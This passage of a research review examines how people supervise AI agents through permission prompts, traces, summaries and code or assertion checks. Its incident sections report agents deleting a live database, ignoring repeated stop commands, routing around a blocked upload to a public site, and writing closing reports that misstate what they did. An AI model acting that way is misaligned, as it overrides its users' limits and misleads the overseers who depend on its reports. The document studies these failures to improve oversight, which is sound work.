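Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measured both kinds of mistake. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and other everyday matters. Each person went through the same 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

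One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They refused 60% of the actions that went too far and 6% of the required ones. Their pooled answers show that they leaned towards approval (c of about 0.7), but they told the two kinds of action apart (d′ of about 1.8) far better than the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment told correct assertions from incorrect ones.

The task was easier in several ways. The prompts described each action in plain language and named the data, recipient or amount involved, so participants did not have to work out the consequences from a command. There were only 18 prompts, too few for much of a habit to form. Seven of them were for actions that went too far, a far higher share than a supervisor is likely to see at work. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. Participants spent about eight seconds on each decision,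 which shows that clearly worded prompts need not take long to read. At that pace, 200 prompts would take less than half an hour.

Some of the approvals were also reasonable. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, participants refused 68% of the actions that went too far.

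Cutting the number of prompts did not visibly help. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left participants to judge the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These 44 people refused 54% of those seven actions, slightly less than the group that saw every prompt. The session may have been too short for the smaller number of prompts to make a difference.

The remaining 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group stopped only 40% of the actions that went too far. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the prompt appeared. When the assistant then asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two thirds of the time.

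Yan could not determine why this group approved more. The comparison is also imperfect. People saw prompts only for the categories they had set to "ask", and Yan later recruited extra participants for this group alone, though the result was similar without them. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling did not reflect how much they had stopped the agent from doing.

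### Time to intervene

A supervisor's good judgement is of little use if it comes too late to stop the action. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly documented incidents into 12 overlapping types of failure. In 60 incidents, the failure was visible but people had no meaningful opportunity to stop the action before it took effect. In 54 of those, the agent had high autonomy, meaning it took the lead while people only delegated, approved or observed.

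A coding agent working on a routine task in a test system deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with the backups stored with it, in about nine seconds. It used an access key that someone had issued for managing web domains but that also permitted deletions in the live system. Anyone watching would have had those nine seconds to notice the mistake, understand it and stop the agent. A permission prompt would have removed the time limit, but the supervisor would still have needed to know what the key could do.

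In another incident, an agent at a financial services firm exported 45,000 customer records after a deceptive request. The export didn't require approval, and it was logged only after the data had left.

Supervisors who get fewer prompts have to notice more problems on their own. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. This clearly helps when the interruptions were for harmless commands, but it also gives a mistake that the classifier misses more time to spread before anyone looks.

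A supervisor who objects in time may still fail to stop the system. In 42 incidents, someone recognised the problem and tried to stop the system or hand control to a person, but failed. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw start deleting her email. From her phone, she repeatedly told it to stop, but it kept going until she got to her computer and ended the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

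As Yan notes, she had told the agent to "confirm before acting". An instruction like this is part of the model's input, and the model may fail to follow it. A permission prompt is more reliable because the surrounding program blocks the action until the user answers, whatever the model does. Such failures also occur when the system has low autonomy, as it did in 25 of the 42 incidents. For example, Replika's chatbots continued their sexual advances after users had rejected them.

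Wang and colleagues caution that their counts do not show how common each failure is. The public record probably contains too many severe cases, and an error that a supervisor caught at a prompt would rarely appear in it. They also use two levels of autonomy that group an agent whose user approved a plan with one whose user saw only a final summary. The data therefore cannot show which kind of approval would have prevented the most harm.

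A refusal can also fail because it blocks one action but leaves the agent's goal in place. In an incident at Anthropic, an agent could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt. A supervisor who refuses `dropdb customers` might get a request a minute later to run a "cleanup" script that contains the same command.

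After a refusal, the system in *Shall We Approve?* gives the agent the reason and instructs it not to attempt the same operation in another form. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. In Claude Code, supervisors can already add a comment when they refuse a prompt. In the database example, the comment "verify the new copy first" would give the agent much more information than a refusal alone, but only a supervisor who has spotted the fault could write it.

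## Checking a finished run from its trace

Many people would rather leave an agent to work and judge the result when they come back, so they depend on the trace. Reading all of it can take longer than doing the task by hand, and a shorter version may leave out the step that went wrong.

### What a trace contains

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft system that lets users edit a plan before the agent starts, lists the planned steps of a run, describes each action and summarises each group of actions. It also keeps screenshots of the browser, which the user can open from the matching action. The record ends with a final answer and a summary of the process.

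Such records soon get long. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, describes a 210-step run in which an agent handled an expense claim. At step 124, the agent noted that a bill was dated 19 March instead of 20 March and planned to correct it. It later claimed success, but the work failed verification. The entry at step 124 would give a supervisor something specific to check, but they would first have to find it in the full record.

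The agent's closing message is much quicker to read than the full log but covers little of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared closing messages with the logs of real coding sessions, which averaged about 65 actions. The messages mentioned about one action in 11, and a language model that saw only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. The share of actions mentioned was much the same in sessions where someone later had to correct the agent, so a supervisor can't treat a message that leaves out a lot as a sign of trouble.

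The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its message tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. In the database example, the message might list copying, verifying, switching and deleting in the approved order even though the agent deleted first.

These results rely partly on a language model that matched claims to actions. In a check of 99 claims that simple rules could not place, the model marked 66 as supported by the log, while hand coding gave only 36. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusion about how many claims were false.

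### The aquarium passes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check Magentic-UI's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could change the plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results measure how well the person and the agent did together. One task was to work out how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save on four visits a year to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

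The saving is four times the price of the family's daily tickets, minus the price of the passes. The result is right only if the prices are. If the agent guesses one child's daily ticket $5 too low, the saving comes out $20 too low.

Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which happened in six attempts. Only three of the six people affected noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

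The task also involved choices that nobody had specified. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. The agent still failed to get the resident prices for both of them.

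For failed runs like these, the reviewers in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) look for the "first consequential error", the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduces the agent's chance of completing the task with the actions it has left. In the six aquarium runs, that would probably be the estimated price. Everything after it may be correct, so a supervisor who checks only the multiplication could find nothing wrong.

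The trace can also be false. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes and believed the log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two. Another participant noticed that the agent was not using an aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so the failure rates are weak evidence about agents in general. Running three tasks at once may also have made people less careful, though many expected to use agents this way.

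### Process displays and outcome displays

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays and asked people whether the answers from finished runs were correct. Eight participants had also taken part in the first study. Each display came with two wrong answers and one correct one, and the original trace was always available.

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. Participants caught 9 of 23 wrong answers (39%).
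- A text with citations justified the answer and briefly described the process. Clicking an underlined phrase opened the relevant screenshots. Participants caught 12 of 23 (52%).
- A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions it had made. Participants caught 15 of 23 (65%).

Participants accepted all 12 correct answers with the specification, compared with 11 with the flowchart and 10 with the citations, so false alarms don't explain the specification's lead. For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information to confirm" as a correct response.

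The ranking is still uncertain. Each display had its own tasks, so the specification may have come with errors that were easier to find. The samples are also small. Even if we treat every answer as independent, the 95% interval is about 22% to 59% for the flowchart and 45% to 81% for the specification.

People also spent longer with the specification, almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the flowchart or the citations. They went back to the original trace eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. The specification may have helped because it showed people what to check, or because it was so disconnected from the process that they had to read more, which some complained about. Participants ranked the original trace last in overall preference, but the eight who also ranked the displays for checking an answer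 put it first.

### The combined interface

The third study tested an interface that linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot, with the evidence highlighted. Symbols showed whether a requirement was met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer.

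| | Ordinary trace | Combined interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

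Accuracy rose with the interface only because people raised two fewer false alarms. They did not catch more errors. The drop in false alarms would raise the pooled d′ from about 1.5 to 2.1, but that increase depends on two answers and on the standard correction for a rate of zero.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were much less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one. With the combined interface, they were about equally confident in both cases, so their confidence could no longer be used to pick which acceptances to recheck.

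Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. Catching a wrong answer took 41 seconds less with the new interface, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so *g* is −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

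The 95% interval for that effect runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with anything from a very large saving of time to none. For overall accuracy, *g* is 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94. The interface might have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate, and 12 participants were too few to tell.

The effect on confidence in wrong acceptances (*g* = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88) is the only one of nine reported effects whose interval excludes zero. If the interface had no effect on anything and the nine comparisons were independent, at least one interval would still exclude zero more than a third of the time. The estimate also comes from only 11 wrong acceptances with each interface, some of them by the same people. The finding justifies measuring confidence in a larger study, but it does not establish that such interfaces cause false confidence.

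Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the interfaces that would matter to a supervisor with less time.

### Why wrong answers pass

In the second study, the most common reason people gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can visit the right website and still misread the price. In He and colleagues' experiment, the plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the itinerary was still wrong. A flowchart may encourage people to accept wrong answers because it shows the sequence of actions more clearly than what happened in each one.

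Other participants felt reassured because evidence existed, even though they had not read all of it. Some did not open every screenshot for a claim. In the third study, people often checked the parts that had a clear answer, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched the screenshot, and missed an error elsewhere. This partial checking may be why they felt confident.

The ticks beside requirements could also be wrong. The researchers made the displays by hand but followed the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. They suspect that rows of green ticks contributed to the higher confidence, but did not test this. A working product would have to produce the ticks automatically and could add more mistakes. A tick would be better evidence than the agent's own account only if it came from a separate check of the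 result.

A trace records what the agent did, so it may not show what the agent failed to look for. In the third study, all 12 participants thought the agent had not been thorough enough on at least one task. One explained that they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete. In the aquarium example, listing the failed search as "youth price not found, estimated" would have exposed the problem. Listing failed searches would not have helped with the nightly import of orders, because nobody had searched for other programs that used the database.

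Automatic error markers have a similar limit, because they show only the failures that software reports. In an example from *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a display called VibeTrace marks failed steps in red. A user opens three of them and realises that the agent finished its research but could not turn it into a web page, partly because it lacked permission to save files. The software had reported those failures, but it reports no error when an agent guesses a ticket price, so the guess would go unmarked.

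### Errors that change the shape of a run

A larger study gives a more favourable picture of process displays. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of AI agents reviewed finished runs in 46 sessions. In half of the sessions, participants saw the request, a progress checklist and the result. In the other half, they also had a graph of the run, where they could open each step, see its inputs and outputs, and rerun it.

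With the graph, participants correctly judged that the task had gone wrong in 15 of 23 sessions (65%), compared with 7 of 23 (30%) without it. The benefit depended on the error:

| What went wrong | Caught without the graph | Caught with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and irrelevant articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Nothing wrote the non-fiction books to a third sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
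| The agent read the old reviews but did not use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent took a fictional place in a CV for a European one | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The graph helped most when the error changed the structure of the run. One participant saw branches leading to two sheets and realised that there should have been a third. The fictional place did not change the structure, because the agent had taken all the right steps but made a wrong judgement in one of them. The estimated aquarium price was the same kind of error.

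This partly explains why a graph did well here and a flowchart did badly in the earlier study. The comparisons also differed. The flowchart was compared with other summaries, and everyone in that study could open the full trace. Wu and colleagues compared their graph with an alternative that gave people little information about individual steps.

How people used the evidence also seems to matter. People who looked only at the output judged correctly in just one of ten sessions. One participant accepted the CV run after counting three CVs and three rows in the finished sheet. When people compared sources, for example by checking the output against the request or rerunning a step, they judged correctly in 17 of 23 sessions. People examined only the graph in two sessions and failed in both. However, participants chose their own methods, so more careful people may have been both more likely to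 compare sources and better at finding errors.

Every run in the experiment contained an error, so the results cannot show whether the graph made people better at telling good runs from bad or only more suspicious. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a correct judgement were about 14 times higher with the graph, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 105.

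### Reports with citations

A research agent often produces a report with citations, which let the reader check a claim without going through the whole run, but few readers seem to use them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and showed them answers with zero, one or five citations. Participants checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), even though hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking.

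Participants who got random citations, taken from answers to other people's questions, still trusted the answers more than people who saw no citations, though less than people whose citations were relevant. Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. They may have checked because they had doubts, or begun to doubt because of what they found. The experiment used short answers from a chatbot in March 2024 and did not test whether people caught wrong answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), participants opened or hovered over references less than 25% of the time on every platform, yet mostly gave high satisfaction ratings.

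It matters if a supervisor doesn't check the citations, because many are poor. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search and research tools, found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% and that some tools listed sources they never cited in the text. Newer tools may do better.

The layout of sources can get people to read them more. *Seeing to Think* (2026) recruited 372 people to write essays with a chatbot. Those who had to expand the sources themselves read them more often than those with other layouts. But showing people the evidence more directly may not change what they do with the text. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that sets an AI answer's claims beside claims and evidence from the source documents. The 26 researchers who used it trusted the answers less than they did with ordinary citations, but they edited the text in much the same way. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated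 interface kept them from using the evidence properly.

### When the standard of correctness moves

Scoring these reviews requires a fixed idea of a correct result, but people change theirs as they go. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, some participants added dishes after seeing the menu or asked for a different format after seeing the file. One asked for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, got five of the six, and decided this was "probably good enough".

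The result that participant accepted was unsound under the original request, but accepting it was correct under the standard they now held. The researchers adjusted their scoring to follow participants' changes, and counted five failures in ten recipe attempts. Only one attempt produced the intended answer, so stricter scoring would have counted nine failures.

If people are held to their original request, a harmless change of mind counts as a missed error. But if the standard is whatever they end up accepting, they can hardly make a mistake. Researchers could ask participants to write down their requirements beforehand and record every change with a reason. This would help distinguish someone who no longer needs the sixth recipe from someone who never noticed it was missing.

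An answer key may also contain assumptions that the supervisor doesn't share. One benchmark task about shipping prices assumes that the parcel is not going to a home address, apparently because the website makes users tick a box if it is. Magentic-UI made similar assumptions, treating the family as Washington residents at the Seattle Children's Museum but as non-residents at the aquarium, where residents must tick a box. A supervisor who lives in Seattle could reject the aquarium answer for a good reason and still be marked wrong.

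Even trained reviewers disagree about finished runs. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two language models labelled 150 runs and disagreed about the verdict or the kind of failure in 74 of them. Two groups of people then reviewed those runs and 30 others. They had to separate the agent's real failures from cases where the automatic checker had rejected a valid result or the task was broken.

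*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an expert who re-examined 30 runs from a set with human labels and judged that eight should not count as successes. In one, the task asked for an item pictured in a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose a mobile one. Automated verifiers also agreed less with human labels on the agent's process than on its outcome, which the paper attributes to process being more subjective to judge. Scoring supervisors on the process therefore requires explicit rules, such as the company's rule about backups in the database example. Without such rules, two examiners could read the same trace and disagree about whether the supervisor should have rejected it.

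## Finding defects in code, tests and assertions

Code is the best-studied kind of agents' work because running a program can often show whether it is correct. If a billing program should subtract refunds and doesn't, a single refund will produce a wrong total, which can settle a disagreement between two reviewers. Experimenters can also introduce an error by changing one line of a working program, then run a participant's correction to see whether it works.

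A program is right or wrong only relative to a statement of what it should do, and such statements can be vague. Many researchers use HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python problems. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found HumanEval contains incorrect test cases, incorrect reference solutions and imprecise problem descriptions.

### Common bugs in AI-written code

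Gao and colleagues reviewed 126 studies and sorted the reported bugs into categories:

| Kind of bug | What goes wrong | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The program gives a wrong result or does the wrong thing | 83% |
| Stability | The program crashes in some situations, runs slowly or is hard to maintain | 59% |
| Syntax | The code breaks the rules of the programming language | 48% |
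| System | The program misuses memory, files or other resources | Under 30% |
| Test | The code that should test the program is itself faulty | 9% |

Each percentage is the share of studies in which a type of mistake appeared, so a rare mistake that turned up once in every study would score 100%. The evidence also comes largely from one family of models and from short exercises. OpenAI's GPT series appears in 85% of the studies, and half rely on public collections of problems such as HumanEval.

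For a supervisor, it matters most whether a bug stops the program. A missing bracket stops it immediately. Models also sometimes refer to functions or libraries that don't exist, which usually causes an error when the program tries to use them. With a logic error, the program runs but gives a wrong answer. In one of the reviewed studies, a model turned a lease into a smart contract, a blockchain program that carries out an agreement automatically. The lease stated its amounts in US dollars, but the program treated them as Ether, a cryptocurrency. A rent of $1,000 could then become 1,000 Ether, a far larger sum, without any error message.

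Gao and colleagues also describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found most bugs in AI-written code easy to identify. The difficult ones came from misunderstood requests, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases (unusual inputs such as an empty list). These difficult bugs also most resembled the bugs human developers make.

The review leaves out studies that are mainly about security. Security flaws often go unnoticed because a program can work normally for its users and still let an attacker in. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, tested seven popular models. All seven wrote code with vulnerabilities, most of critical or high severity. But Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, found 56 vulnerabilities in 2,315 pieces of GPT-written code from real exchanges with developers, and concluded that such code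 is about as likely to be vulnerable as code that developers write themselves.

### An experiment with silent defects

Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether people catch silent defects when a coding agent delivers work that seems finished. Each of their 36 participants did six short Python tasks that gym software might need, such as merging class times or totalling members' charges. For each task, the agent wrote one function straight into the file. Participants could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reread the requirements. To hand in the work, they had to pass automatic checks whose contents they could not see. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

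Two of the tasks came with correct code. Two came with code that failed the checks and had a comment pointing out the problem. The other two came with code that had silent defects. Participants did one task of each kind in each of two rounds, and saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second.

One participant did not attempt the last silent-defect task, which left 71 cases. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%), but the rate varied widely between tasks:

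| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Merges classes that are only back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from every class after their first | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest one made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
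| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The defect in the class times is a one-character error in which the code uses "less than or equal to" where it should use "less than". The program correctly handles classes that clearly overlap or clearly don't, so to expose the defect by testing, a participant had to try two classes in the same room, one starting exactly when the other ended.

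The overall rate of 39% therefore depends on which defects were chosen as well as on the participants' ability. The rate might have been about 75% if all six defects had been like the refund defect, and under 10% if all six had been like the class times defect.

### Why a generic check misses the refund

Reduced to its essentials, the faulty billing code would look something like this:

```python
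total = 0
for charge in charges:
    if charge.status == "approved":
        total = total + charge.amount
```

The program should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. This version has no line for refunds, so it ignores them too. Three tests give these results:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 |
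| An approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 |
| An approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 |

The test with the cancelled charge cannot reveal this defect, though it may seem thorough because it covers one of the special rules in the requirements. Rerunning an example that contains no refund cannot reveal it either. Asking the agent to "check the code" leaves the choice of test to the system that got the rule wrong. The test with the refund works because it targets a specific way the program could fail. A participant could also find the defect by looking in the code for the line that subtracts refunds.

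Participants caught this defect more often than any other, so it is not typical of the defects they missed. Targeted tests helped with other defects too. One participant noticed that the supplied example did not cover tags that differ only in capitalization, tried some, and saw the program fail.

### Where the reviews failed

To see how far each review got, Dissanayake and colleagues combined the activity logs with participants' messages to the agent and the code they ran:

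| Stage | Cases that reached it | Why other cases did not |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 | 6 relied on the required check alone |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 40 | 23 had only generic checks |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 5 examined an unrelated risk |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
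| Fixed the defect | 26 | 4 did not manage to fix it |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading and editing the code directly, which brings the total to 28.

Most participants were willing to check, but many did not choose a useful check. In 29 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, the participant never checked anything specific to the task. When participants made such a check, they went on to fix the defect in 26 of 40 cases. Teaching everyone to write targeted tests might not raise the overall fix rate to that level, because better programmers may be more likely both to choose a relevant check and to understand its result.

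Sorting the checks into these stages also required judgement. A second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the data and agreed with the first researcher 75% of the time. The measure of success covers only seeded defects, so it gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a d′.

### Confidence, time and skill

In 34 of the 43 unfixed cases (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. After seeing their first-round results, participants fixed more defects in the second round, but their average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed (from 4.17 to 4.09, a difference that could be due to chance).

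Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. These averaged 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People who generally rated themselves higher did not check more, so the ratings were not useful for comparing people. A team could still ask reviewers which changes they had checked less thoroughly than usual and have someone recheck them. However, participants gave their ratings after the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel more thorough.

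Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. This doesn't show that more time would have helped those who missed it, since some of the extra time must have gone into repairing and retesting the code. Time was also a poor predictor of success across tasks. The billing task had the highest success rate and the shortest average time (6.1 minutes), while the class-times task took an average of 8.7 minutes and only one person in 12 succeeded.

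Participants who fixed a defect spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't fix one. This fits the idea that they were reading and thinking, though the researchers could not observe that directly. Gaze and heart measurements did not reliably separate successful reviews from unsuccessful ones.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. People who rated themselves as beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This difference matters because agents let people produce programs they could not have written, and the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident in their programs. Experience with AI agents had no measurable association with success.

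### After a visible failure

A failed check gives a supervisor a reason to look harder. Dissanayake and colleagues expected this extra care to carry over to the next task, but overall, participants fixed about four in ten silent defects whether or not they had already encountered a visible failure in the same round.

The timing may have mattered, though. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after the visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Seeing the agent get one task right may have been enough to restore their trust in it.

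The 11 cases came from only six participants. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but it was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), and one more fix in the smaller group would probably have made it inconclusive. The researchers call the finding suggestive. If it holds up, teams can't rely on an agent's occasional obvious failures to keep reviewers alert, especially as agents improve and those failures become rarer.

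### Reviewing an assertion instead of the code

People often miss defects in code and take a long time to read it, so some researchers propose giving them something shorter to review, such as an assertion. For the billing program, an assertion might be that the total equals the approved charges minus the refunds. If a supervisor confirms that one line, the computer can check it every time the program runs. The assertion serves as a small specification, so the supervisor doesn't have to follow how the program calculates the total.

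This works only if people can tell a correct assertion from an incorrect one. The 86 programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, about two thirds of them professional developers, did this poorly (d′ of about 0.6), recognising 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. For each assertion, they saw a Python function and a description of what it should do. They were told to assume that the function was correct and to judge whether the assertion described it.

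Unlike the participants, real supervisors would use the assertion to check code they do not yet trust. They could not compare the assertion with a program known to be right, which might make the task harder. But they might understand the purpose of their own program better than participants understood a stranger's.

### An assertion that most people accepted

One function in the experiment takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. For the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it returns [2, 3]. A model wrote this incorrect assertion, in which `l1` and `l2` are the two lists and `ret` is the function's result:

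```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The expression on the right keeps each value from the first list that is also in the second list and occurs exactly once in the result, then sorts the values it kept. It seems to cover everything in the description: shared elements, no repeats and sorted order.

Suppose the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. They share only the number 1, so the function correctly returns [1]. The assertion works through the first list as follows:

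1. It keeps the first 1, which is in the second list and occurs once in the result.
2. It keeps the other 1 for the same reason.
3. It drops the 2, which is not in the second list.

This produces [1, 1], but the function correctly returns [1], so the assertion fails. The mistake is in the last condition, which counts how often a value occurs in the result. The function has already removed repeats from the result, so the condition doesn't filter out repeats in the first list.

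Neither example in the function's description has a repeat in the first list, so the assertion passes on both. A programmer who tried only those examples would miss the error, just as a test without a refund would not reveal the error in the billing program. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised it as incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function recognised it as correct.

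That was the largest gap of this kind among the 26 functions. Each assertion received only about 14 answers on average, so the individual percentages are rough. Programmers leaned towards acceptance overall, but for one function, 82% of participants spotted the incorrect assertion and only 18% recognised the correct one.

An assertion like the one about the lists can stop a working program. It could also lead an agent to damage the program, because an agent told to make the assertion pass might change the function to return repeats.

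Assertions can also be too weak. The correct assertion for this function requires every returned element to be in both lists and the result to be sorted without repeats. A faulty function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, just as a tool that copies nothing satisfies the badly chosen Lean theorem about copying records. A supervisor therefore has to check that the assertion allows every right result and that it excludes the wrong ones.

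Kaufman and colleagues asked participants to rate how completely each assertion described the function. Correct assertions that could detect more bugs tended to get higher ratings, which the researchers take as a sign that programmers have an intuitive sense of completeness. But the correlation was only 0.18, so a rating is a poor guide to whether a particular assertion is strong enough.

### Comments did not help

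Language models often add comments to code to explain in ordinary language what it does. Kaufman and colleagues predicted that comments would help people judge assertions, and registered this prediction publicly. They showed each assertion either without a comment or with one of four kinds:

- An exact comment meant the same as the assertion.
- An under-specified comment left out a condition.
- An over-specified comment added a condition.
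- An incorrect comment both left out and added conditions.

The under-specified comment for the correct assertion about the two lists mentioned that the elements are in both lists and sorted but did not mention repeats.

Comments did not improve accuracy overall, and even exact comments brought no significant gain over having none. Participants took 105 to 115 seconds per assertion with a comment and 94 seconds without one.

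Under-specified comments seemed to make judgements less accurate. The odds of a correct judgement were 42% lower with under-specified comments than with exact ones (*p* = 0.037). Accuracy was 54% with under-specified comments and 63% with no comment, though that difference could be due to chance. Participants were nevertheless more confident with an under-specified comment than with none (4.25 versus 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5, *p* = 0.005).

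The evidence for lower accuracy is weaker than the evidence for higher confidence, because the researchers compared several kinds of comment without correcting for the number of comparisons. Still, an incomplete comment could plausibly mislead. For example, a comment on the incorrect list assertion that mentioned only shared elements and sorting would have drawn attention away from the one condition that was wrong.

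Comments may also affect whether programmers use AI-written code. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers an AI-written solution to a JavaScript problem, with or without comments, and measured how closely the programmers' submissions resembled it. Comments significantly affected the resemblance, regardless of the programmers' expertise. Kaufman and colleagues cite this as evidence that comments can increase adoption. If so, comments may make people more willing to use code without making them better at judging it.

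### How programmers looked for errors

To learn why people succeeded or failed, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. Participants usually read the description or the comment first, then checked their understanding against the code. Many compared the description with the assertion one condition at a time, which works well if a condition is missing. For example, when a function should accept only whole numbers, participants noticed that the incorrect assertion did not require whole numbers. The method works less well for the assertion about the two lists, where every requirement seems to have a matching condition.

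Participants also tried examples that might make an assertion fail. They did this in 18 of the 29 cases in which they judged an assertion incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected an error and wanted to confirm it. They only occasionally did so when the assertion seemed right. Trying an empty list or a list with repeats would be most useful then, because the supervisor is about to accept the assertion. The experiment did not test whether people who make a habit of trying such examples catch more errors.

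Intuition was unreliable. Participants relied on it at least partly in 12 of the 50 cases and were wrong in seven of those, out of 11 wrong judgements overall. In the main experiment, participants who accepted an incorrect assertion took an average of 97 seconds, while those who recognised the error took 123.

Neither programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted accuracy, but more proficient programmers did better in the experiment with silent defects. Judging a short logical statement may require a different skill from reading and testing a program. Chance may also explain one of the two results, since Dissanayake and colleagues had few beginners and few advanced programmers.

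### Reviewing tests

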